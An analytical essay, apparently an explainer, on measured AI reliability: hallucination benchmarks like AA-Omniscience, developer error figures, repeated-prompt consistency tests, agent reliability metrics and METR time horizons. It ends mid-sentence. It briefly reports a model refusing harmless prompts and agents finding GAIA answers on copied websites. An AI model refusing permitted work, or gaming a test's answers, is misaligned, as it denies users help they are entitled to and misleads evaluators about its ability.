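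Other theorists study programs that see valid examples from an unknown language, meaning a set of permitted strings, and must produce new ones. As Das and Srivastava recount, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a program can eventually do this correctly without ever identifying the language. But according to Kalai and colleagues, later work found that for many languages, a model that goes beyond its examples either produces some invalid output or leaves out part of the valid range, which is called mode collapse.

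Research in 2026 has examined how many errors a program must make to avoid this loss. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows a program to keep making errors forever at a limited rate, and proves that raising the limit lets programs succeed on additional collections of languages. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), subtitled "Sparse Hallucination Beats Mode Collapse", proves an impossibility result for programs that must eventually stop making errors. These results apply to learners of any design, but they concern tasks that call for a wide range of valid outputs, whereas an accountant who asks for the total of an invoice needs only one.

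## Are models making fewer factual errors?

No theorem sets a minimum error rate for transformers, so finding out how often they are wrong requires testing them. The results are easy to misread because "hallucination rate" means different things in different tests. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate could be reported as 10% of all questions, 11% of the questions it answered, or 50% of the questions it didn't get right.

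### A test that penalizes wrong answers

The clearest public record comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In November 2025 it released *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The test was designed to avoid rewarding guesses, a flaw that Kalai and colleagues had found in most influential tests. A program based on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models have to answer from memory, without a search engine.

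Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining to answer. The total, now called the net score, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. The paper reports that all but three models scored below zero at launch, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

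The company also publishes each model's accuracy, meaning the share of all questions it gets right, and a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

This formula excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not what share of its answers are wrong.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that on 7 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists it first, rounding the rate to 4%. The 4.2% is a share of the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, so Voss is wrong to describe the model as hallucinating at 4.2% "on factual questions". If Carbon answers exactly 45% of all questions correctly, it answers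 about 2% wrongly (4.2% of the remaining 55%) and declines about 53%, counting partly right answers as declined. About 95% of the answers it gives are then right.

The 45% condition excludes models that get a low rate by answering very few questions. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's published list, at 1%.

### Answering more or erring less

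Carbon no longer leads when models are ranked by how many questions they answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gets 79% of the questions right and has the best net score, 67. This implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% accurate | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45% | 79% |
| Wrong | 2% | 12% |
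| Declined or partly right | 53% | 9% |
| Right among questions answered | 95% | 87% |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | about 57% |
| Net score | 43 | 67 |

Carbon gets between 45% and about 66% of the questions right. The upper limit follows from its net score, which is below the top three. Fable 5.2 holds all three, at different settings, and the lowest is 64. Carbon makes so few errors that it would beat 64 if it got more than about 66% of the questions right. It therefore answers between 47% and 67% of the questions, compared with Fable's 91%, and between 95% and 98% of its answers are right.

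The better choice depends on what an error costs. If a right answer saves $20, a declined question costs nothing, and Carbon is 45% accurate, Fable is worth more until an undetected error costs about $70. Above that, Carbon is worth more, and it still saves money overall until an error costs about $390. Neither model meets the 98% standard from the earlier $1,000 example when answering from memory, although Carbon would come close at the top of its range.

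A user can move a model along this trade-off. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a First Page Sage study in which adding an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. The leaderboard reflects each model's default level of caution, so it can't show how Fable would compare with Carbon if both answered the same share of questions.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to the 9% of questions it now declines or half-answers. It would be right on 88% of the questions and wrong on the same 12%. But its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 100%, because all of its remaining failures would be wrong answers. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a 10% weight in its overall intelligence index and the absence of hallucination 5%, so the improved Fable would lose about one point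 on the index. The share of a model's answers that are right and the share of questions it answers are safer guides to whether to rely on it.

### The trend since November 2025

The models with the best net scores have improved a lot in a year. The other columns in the table are calculated from the published net scores, accuracy figures and hallucination rates.

| Date | Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Right among questions answered |
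|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| Late November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | about 55% | about 42% | about 57% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | at most 56% | at most 23% | at least 71% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 87% |

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes Gemini 3 Pro's lead mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, the previous most accurate model. In March, Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest accuracy of any model, 56%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have been more accurate, so its extra 20 points came from giving fewer wrong answers. Between March and December, the leading model's accuracy rose by at least 23 points, while its errors fell by up to half.

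The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* fell too. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement gives both figures). By April 2026 the lowest was Grok 4.20's 17%, and Carbon has since reached 4%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for version 1.1, removing questions that had become so easy that they no longer helped tell models apart. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 33 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

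Developers don't seem to have achieved this improvement by training on the test questions. They can download a tenth of the original questions, but Artificial Analysis keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average.

The leading model in November 2025 got 46% of the answers it gave wrong, and the leading model a year later got 13% wrong. At that pace, errors would fall tenfold in nearly two years, about as long as Karpathy's faster estimate for one "nine" at Tesla. The comparison between the two years is rough, since the questions changed and the leading model wasn't always the one whose answers were most often right. It suggests steady progress on hard questions, though not fast enough to go from 87% of answers right to 99.9% by 2030.

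Further gains will be harder to measure on this test. If Carbon is wrong on 2.3% of 3,000 questions, it makes only about 69 errors. Suppose 1% of the official answers are wrong and Carbon answers half of those questions correctly. The graders would then mark 15 of its right answers as errors, more than a fifth of the 69.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work, on 26 October 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* suggests using it to enter details from incoming invoices into accounting software, where a wrong figure matters, and calls the model "a significant step up on factuality". According to Blake, the factual error rate on OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with the model set to reason only briefly.

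Blake reads 16.7% as the share of responses that still contain an error, or about one in six. But the figures appear to come from the internal test that Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, describes as using "prompts designed to trick models". Blake concludes that 16.7% is "the floor, not the ceiling" for what companies will experience, but it is more likely to be the ceiling. A company that gives Terra clearly printed invoices should see far fewer errors than a tester who is trying to trick it, although we can't tell from this test how many fewer.

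Tests made from hard cases can also exaggerate improvement. Model B from the first section has a 5% chance of failing any task on any run. If its developer collects 100 tasks that it failed and runs the same model on them again, it will fail only about five, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 5% with no change in the model. For a fair comparison, the tester has to do new runs of both the old and the new model, on cases chosen without regard to whether the old one had failed them.

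OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's leading model in September, warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic" in some of its safety tests, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. For tests of resistance to malicious prompts, OpenAI expected older models to do worse, because the prompts had been written to defeat them. The warning should apply to factual tests too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, lists under hallucinations a test of performance "in cases flagged by users", and users mostly flag answers that an earlier model got wrong.

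Some companies announce only the relative change in errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. A cut of 52.5% could take the error rate from 20% to 9.5%, or from 1% to just under 0.5%. A hospital might accept an error rate of 0.5% for some tasks, but surely not 9.5%.

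Outsiders can't easily check these figures, and developers make mistakes in them. OpenAI misconfigured Astra's test on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. It corrected the results 19 days after publishing the model's system card.

### Hard questions and ordinary ones

Testers choose hard questions because easy ones don't separate a good model from a better one. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of the easier half of a test and 42% of the harder half, for an overall score of 70%. If the tester drops the easier half, the model's measured accuracy falls by 28 points even though the model hasn't changed.

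Error rates on ordinary requests are much lower. OpenAI tested three of its models on thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader with web access to check the answers. Aigazine reports the results from the system card for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
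| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

By contrast, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 44% of SimpleQA's short, obscure questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues. The two figures for GPT-5 differ by a factor of 40 because few users ask for facts that obscure, and a typical answer contains many claims that are easy to get right. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures in the table, so progress can also reverse for a time.

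GPT-5.2 meets the 98% standard of the $1,000 example when accuracy is measured by claim (99.2%) but not by whole response (94.2%), so an employer's decision would depend on which column they used. If a single wrong claim can cause the loss, the second figure is the relevant one, because the employer relies on the whole response.

Tests of short facts miss errors in long answers because each question gives a model only one chance to be wrong. GPT-5.2's figures are consistent with each response containing about seven claims that could go wrong independently. A report with 100 such claims would contain at least one error 55% of the time. If errors cluster in a few reports, more reports would be error-free, but a test of single facts can't show whether they do.

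Long answers can contain errors even when the model has been given all the facts. Voss cites a July 2026 Vectara leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarize a document. GPT-5.4 did so in 7% of its summaries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, did so in 3.3%. Kalai and Vempala's minimum doesn't apply to summaries, so better training should be able to remove these errors.

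Some newer tests do check long documents for false statements. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which Artificial Analysis runs, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A panel of three AI judges checks each document against the sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

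For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested, which would make about 7,700 answers. The questions covered information that ordinary people need, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Human graders assessed the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

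The results were better than the title suggests. On many questions the models were accurate and dependable, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. However, chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

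Models did worse on rumours. Two months earlier, Full Fact (2026) had asked several of them about fake images and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its corrections. The civic questions may have been easier because official websites answer them, while more pages may at first repeat a new rumour than refute it. But that doesn't explain the errors models made after the corrections were published, when a search could have found them.

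Full Fact's study is better evidence of the kinds of error that remain than of how common they are. Asking a question 70 times shows whether a chatbot's answer changes, but 22 questions are too few to estimate an error rate across all the facts people look up. A chatbot that got all 22 right every day could still be wrong on up to about 13% of similar questions.

The study doesn't contradict the gains on AA-Omniscience. That test covers obscure facts that models must recall from training, while many of the errors Full Fact found concerned well-known facts that had changed. More training on old text can't fix those errors. A model that has memorized the rate of a state benefit will be wrong once the government changes it, unless it looks up the new rate.

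## Do models get the same question right every time?

A score on a test like AA-Omniscience doesn't show whether a model would get the same questions right again tomorrow. Full Fact tested this with daily questions and found few clear contradictions, but it used only 22 questions. In November 2026, researchers at Google published a much larger test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They gave 544 prompts to 18 models with no tools. People without special knowledge can usually solve each prompt in about a minute. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

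The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants. The variants change the names, the order of the clauses or the picture, and the right answer may change too, but all four prompts call for the same skill. In one family, every picture shows words in letters of different colors. One prompt asks for the color of the third letter of each word, and another asks for the colors of all the vowels.

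### How the family score works

Each model answered each prompt six times. The prompt's pass^4 is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, it equals

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Six correct answers give 100%, five give 33%, four give 7%, and three or fewer give zero. Family pass^4 multiplies the values for the four prompts, so it estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all correct. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 100% to 33%. Family pass@4 is far more lenient, because one correct answer out of the 16 is enough.

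The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4, which requires all 16 answers to be right, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable with that many answers. A model that had a 97.8% chance of answering any prompt correctly, and whose errors were independent, would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. The table compares the actual scores with two calculations. One treats all 16 answers as independent. The other uses each model's measured pass^4 on single prompts and treats only the four prompts as independent of each other.

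| Model | Pass@1 | All 16 answers independent | Only the four prompts independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

The actual scores are far above the first calculation and only slightly above the second. So a model that gets a prompt wrong once will probably get it wrong again, but it will usually get the other three prompts in the family right.

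GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example of a model that fails the same prompts repeatedly. It gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, and its published scores fit only one pattern: it failed 11 prompts all six times, one prompt five times, two prompts once each, and the other 530 never. This nearly matches Model A from the first section, so neither voting nor a second run would catch many of Astra's errors.

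Weaker models vary more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered about 84% of the prompts correctly at least once in four attempts, but only 53% correctly all four times. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That conclusion is too generous to Astra. If a model counts the mugs correctly in three pictures but miscounts them every time in a fourth, it can count mugs, but there is no evidence that it can count the ones in the fourth picture. Different models also tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers, compared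 with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Reviewers had checked that all four prompts followed the same logic and had unambiguous answers, so something else about the variant must have made it harder for models.

### Prompts chosen because models failed them

These scores aren't everyday error rates. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied the same rule to the variants, using those five models and two more. The test therefore excludes questions that every model always answers correctly, and most of what people ask about spelling, dates or simple sums may be of that kind.

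Some prompts were selected because the older models failed them, which also makes those models look worse than they are. Measuring progress from GPT-5.5, which scored 51.7% on family pass^4, would therefore be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better starting point because it wasn't on the panel. It scored 54.2%, against 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and it failed 12.8% of single attempts, against 2.7%. Consistency on easy tasks has clearly improved along with accuracy in this line of models, though both models were tested on prompts that other models had failed.

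Four people tried each original prompt with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers discarded the prompt unless at least three of them solved it. People got 90.8% right on the remaining prompts. Although the selection favored people and worked against models, nine of the 18 models scored above 93% on the full set. The people did not repeat the test, so their family pass^4 is unknown, but someone with a steady 90.8% chance on each prompt would answer all four prompts in a family correctly only 68% of the time.

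The second limit on the results is that about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, according to an AI judge whose labels a second AI judge largely confirmed. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Such mistakes matter much less to a bookkeeper whose figures arrive as text than to an insurer whose model inspects photographs of damaged cars.

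Astra scored 98.3% on the 40 families that test arithmetic, sorting and rule-following, which are mostly text. Given how the score works, Astra must have given exactly one wrong answer in 960 attempts. This is impressive because the prompts were chosen for being difficult for other models, but 40 families are too few to establish an error rate for clerical work in general. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% on the same families, so the choice of model still makes a large difference.

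Family pass^4 also counts a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the prompts were harmless, and these refusals alone lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%. An employer would rather have a refusal than a wrong answer, since a refusal is obvious and somebody else can do the task.

### Why answers change between runs

The random choice of tokens and the rounding differences described in the first section affect an answer mainly when the model doesn't strongly favor one result.

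More reasoning removes much of this variation. With its reasoning effort set to low, Astra wrote an average of 14 tokens of reasoning per prompt and got all four attempts right on 90.7% of the prompts. At its highest setting, it wrote an average of 204 tokens and got all four right on 97.5%. It got at least one attempt right on 97.9% of the prompts at both settings, so the extra reasoning made it more consistent on prompts it could already solve.

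The benefit of higher effort depends on the task. On the arithmetic and rule-following families, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. On vision tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Working through the steps again can expose an arithmetic error, but a model that has misread a picture probably keeps reasoning from the wrong count. Two other Gemini models gained nothing from the higher setting on the test as a whole. A company that chooses the cheapest setting for simple paperwork may therefore be losing reliability on tasks where a few hundred more tokens would improve it, and it can find out only by testing its own model.

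Models sometimes make a mistake only when giving the final answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly among the smallest models, in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Agents have more chances to diverge because each action affects what they see next. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but their agents still behaved differently from run to run. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. On open-ended tasks, the websites can also vary, and an agent that starts with a slightly different search may end up reading a different page.

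Rewording a question can also change whether a model gets it right. The Princeton researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. On τ-bench, the customer-service test, most leading models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, several models lost a lot. A request to change a booking leads to much the same few database commands however the customer phrases it, while an agent can approach a research question in many ways.

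However, the measure of sensitivity to wording is somewhat lenient. It divides an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original tasks. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* results page, that model kept 87% of its accuracy on reworded τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.5 later kept all of its accuracy. But if rewording makes an agent fail two tasks it had passed and pass two it had failed, its accuracy stays the same and it gets a perfect score. Family pass^4 would count the two newly failed tasks as failures.

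### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The sceptics' best evidence that reliability is a separate problem from capability comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose final paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to those in the preprint. The researchers use twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness (coping with faults and rewording), predictability (whether stated confidence matches results) and safety. They average the first three for an overall reliability score and report safety separately so that a good average can't hide rare but severe failures. They conclude that the models have become far more capable in two years but "only slightly more reliable".

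The final version also corrects a mistake in outcome consistency, the metric for whether an agent gets the same result each time. As Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains, the preprint's formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one on which the agent succeeded four times out of five. The new formula is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes in five now score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. The researchers also closed several loopholes through which agents could find GAIA's answers, including websites that had copied them.

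Under the corrected formula, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, because its results never vary. The score falls as the success rate, p, rises from 0 to 0.5. If an agent's success rate on every task improves from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to zero.

Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as well as repeated success, so two of the 15 models have similar scores despite very different accuracy. On τ-bench, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while its *GPT-5.5* page gives 79.5% and 0.83. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, while Haiku did so on three at most and failed every time on at least 16. An airline would consider GPT-5.5 far more dependable,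 but their consistency scores differ by only 0.07. Counting repeated failure may also partly explain why small models are often as consistent as large ones, since an agent that can't do a task will usually fail it on every run.

This choice of formula explains little of the overall lag, because outcome consistency makes up one ninth of the reliability score. Haiku scores 0.70 overall on τ-bench and GPT-5.5 scores 0.89. If the score used the share of tasks completed on every run instead of outcome consistency, the 0.19 difference would grow by about 0.06.

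Robustness flattens the trend more. It compares an agent's accuracy under disturbance with the same agent's accuracy without it, so a poor agent can score as well as a good one. Haiku scores 0.98 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.97. Because robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and is close to its maximum from the start, an agent that fails four tasks in five begins at 0.70 overall and can gain at most 0.30, while its accuracy can rise by almost 0.80. Reliability would therefore have appeared to improve more slowly than accuracy on such a chart under almost any outcome.

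A fairer way to compare the measures is by the share of the distance to a perfect score that each has covered. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| Test and models | Cut in accuracy shortfall | Cut in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 | 74% | about 60% |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 48% | about 40% |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | about 20% |

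On τ-bench, reliability has nearly kept up. On GAIA it hasn't, and Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Its GAIA results imply that when it succeeds at a task once, it fails on a second run 20% to 25% of the time. That is a serious weakness in an unsupervised agent, whichever formula is used to measure consistency. The lag is real for open-ended tasks, but the overall chart exaggerates it for structured ones, which are closer to most factual work.

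### Does a model's confidence reveal its failures?

Even an inconsistent agent could be useful if it flagged the tasks it was likely to have failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. The predictability part of their overall score depends on the average squared difference between this confidence and the result. But an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so the score can rise as accuracy improves even if the confidence ratings are useless for finding errors.

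Discrimination is a better test. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one completed and one failed task, in which the agent was more confident about the completed one. Guessing would give 0.5. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. This looks like progress, although with only 26 tasks, some of the improvement could be luck.

Other recent models have made less progress. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy of all 15 agents, averaging 80.0% over the two tests, but it tied for the lowest average discrimination, at 0.54, meaning it was poor at distinguishing the tasks it got wrong from those it got right. This result supports the Princeton argument more strongly than the overall chart does, because it doesn't depend on how anyone scores consistent failure.

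Suppose an employer uses an agent that is right 80% of the time and has a person check the 20% of answers the agent is least confident in. If the agent's confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, that 20% would contain all the errors, and the employer could use the rest unchecked. If its confidence were no better than chance at separating them, the unchecked answers would still be only 80% right.

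Models also express doubt without being asked for a number. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers in the same way, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether they are right or wrong.

### Are easy questions safe?

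Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) argued in *Nature* that giving models only easy questions wouldn't make up for a lack of good confidence scores. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, they studied several families of models, including early versions of GPT, on tasks such as addition and anagrams. Questions that people found easier were generally easier for the models too. But making the models larger and training them to follow instructions didn't produce a level of difficulty low enough that either the models made no mistakes or people could reliably spot them. The newer models also declined fewer questions than the older ones and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong.

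Those models have since been superseded, and some of the findings are out of date. Developers have begun to reverse the decline in abstention, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show. Zhou and colleagues had already found that larger models were less sensitive to rewording, though some sensitivity remained. Astra made only one error in 960 attempts at arithmetic and rule-following, which comes close to a safe zone for one kind of task, at least when the model has time to reason. At low effort, the same model's family pass^4 on those tasks was only 57.2%, so the zone applies only to a particular model at a particular setting.

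People's sense of what is easy has become a poor guide to which tasks a model will reliably get right. In tests of the original prompts, people did worst on arithmetic and rule-following (76% correct) and best on vision (84%), while the 18 models scored 98% on arithmetic and rule-following and 83% on vision. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, so only the order is comparable. Models also did no better on the prompts that all four people solved (89% correct) than on those that one person had missed (93%). The test contains only prompts that most people can solve and some model has failed, so these results don't refute the broader pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. But a manager who gives a model the tasks that look simplest could easily include ones it always gets wrong. Finding the safe tasks takes repeated trials on the actual work, with the wording and images varied as they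 would be in use.

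## Do errors accumulate over long tasks?

A question on a test takes a model seconds or minutes, but many office jobs take hours, and one early mistake can spoil the result. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models, has long argued that language models are bound to fail at such work. If a model goes wrong at each step with probability e, the chance that it gets all n steps right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

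A model that is right 99% of the time at each step gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun counted every token as a step, so he expected longer outputs to go wrong more often. The same formula also gives some reason for optimism, because each tenfold cut in the error rate per step lets a model work about ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes scores on a test of short questions, but it turns a model that usually fails at 100-step tasks into one that usually succeeds.

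The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the risk at each step is the same whatever the task and whatever happened before. It also assumes that the model can't repair an error. Neither assumption holds well for current models.

### Repairing a mistake

Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra handled easy tasks more consistently when it reasoned for longer. Writing more would make models less accurate if they couldn't repair mistakes, but a model can reread its reasoning and correct a wrong token. Without corrections, a model that writes 10,000 tokens per task could be right 98% of the time only if it averaged no more than about one fatal error per 500,000 tokens.

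Correcting mistakes makes a model much more reliable on long tasks, even if it misses some. Suppose a model makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps are then left with a mistake, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected one rises from 37% to 90%. Programming tools help by reporting an error when code doesn't compile. A bookkeeping agent gets a similar warning when a ledger doesn't balance, but no warning if it applies last year's tax rate to every invoice.

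*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out long tasks, separately from their knowledge and planning. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Models that almost never failed the first turn became less accurate as the task went on. The researchers then varied the number of errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another.

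Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but models that reasoned before answering didn't show it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. These results matter for the dispute about architecture because reasoning is part of the current architecture.

When one error leads to others, the errors aren't independent, and it becomes harder to recover from the first. This doesn't reduce the chance of a perfect run, because a perfect run has no errors to copy. Developers can limit the damage by starting each step from a record free of earlier errors, as Meyerson and colleagues did when their system made a million moves without a mistake.

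### Failures that cluster

Errors can also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model never fails on 90% of a firm's tasks and has a 10% chance of failing at each step of the other 10%. Its average error rate per step is 1%, as in the first row of the table. But it completes 90% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because its errors are concentrated in the same few tasks.

Many large office jobs are collections of short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. If a model gets 99% of invoices right, a batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain errors, but about 990 of the invoices will be correct. The compounding formula gives the chance that the whole batch is perfect, which matters only if one bad invoice makes the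 rest unusable.

METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system. Each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Preparing a company's accounts can be similar, because a payment misclassified in January may affect every later balance.

### How long a task models can complete

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers paid skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. They then gave models the same tasks and fitted a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than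 people.

The paper estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

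Earlier estimates at this length were shaky because METR had few tasks that were long enough. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it still considered any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added harder tasks. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse on the tasks requiring judgment that METR also tried, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

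METR's tasks resemble factual work in having checkable answers, but there are two large differences. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while a clerk often has to work out what a colleague wanted. METR also grades them with software, and it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead.

### The half-life model

A model that fails half the time on 27-hour tasks isn't dependable at that length. To estimate how short a task must be for dependable work, the philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the continuous version of LeCun's formula. Success then declines with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, which we can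 call T. The chance of completing a task of length t is

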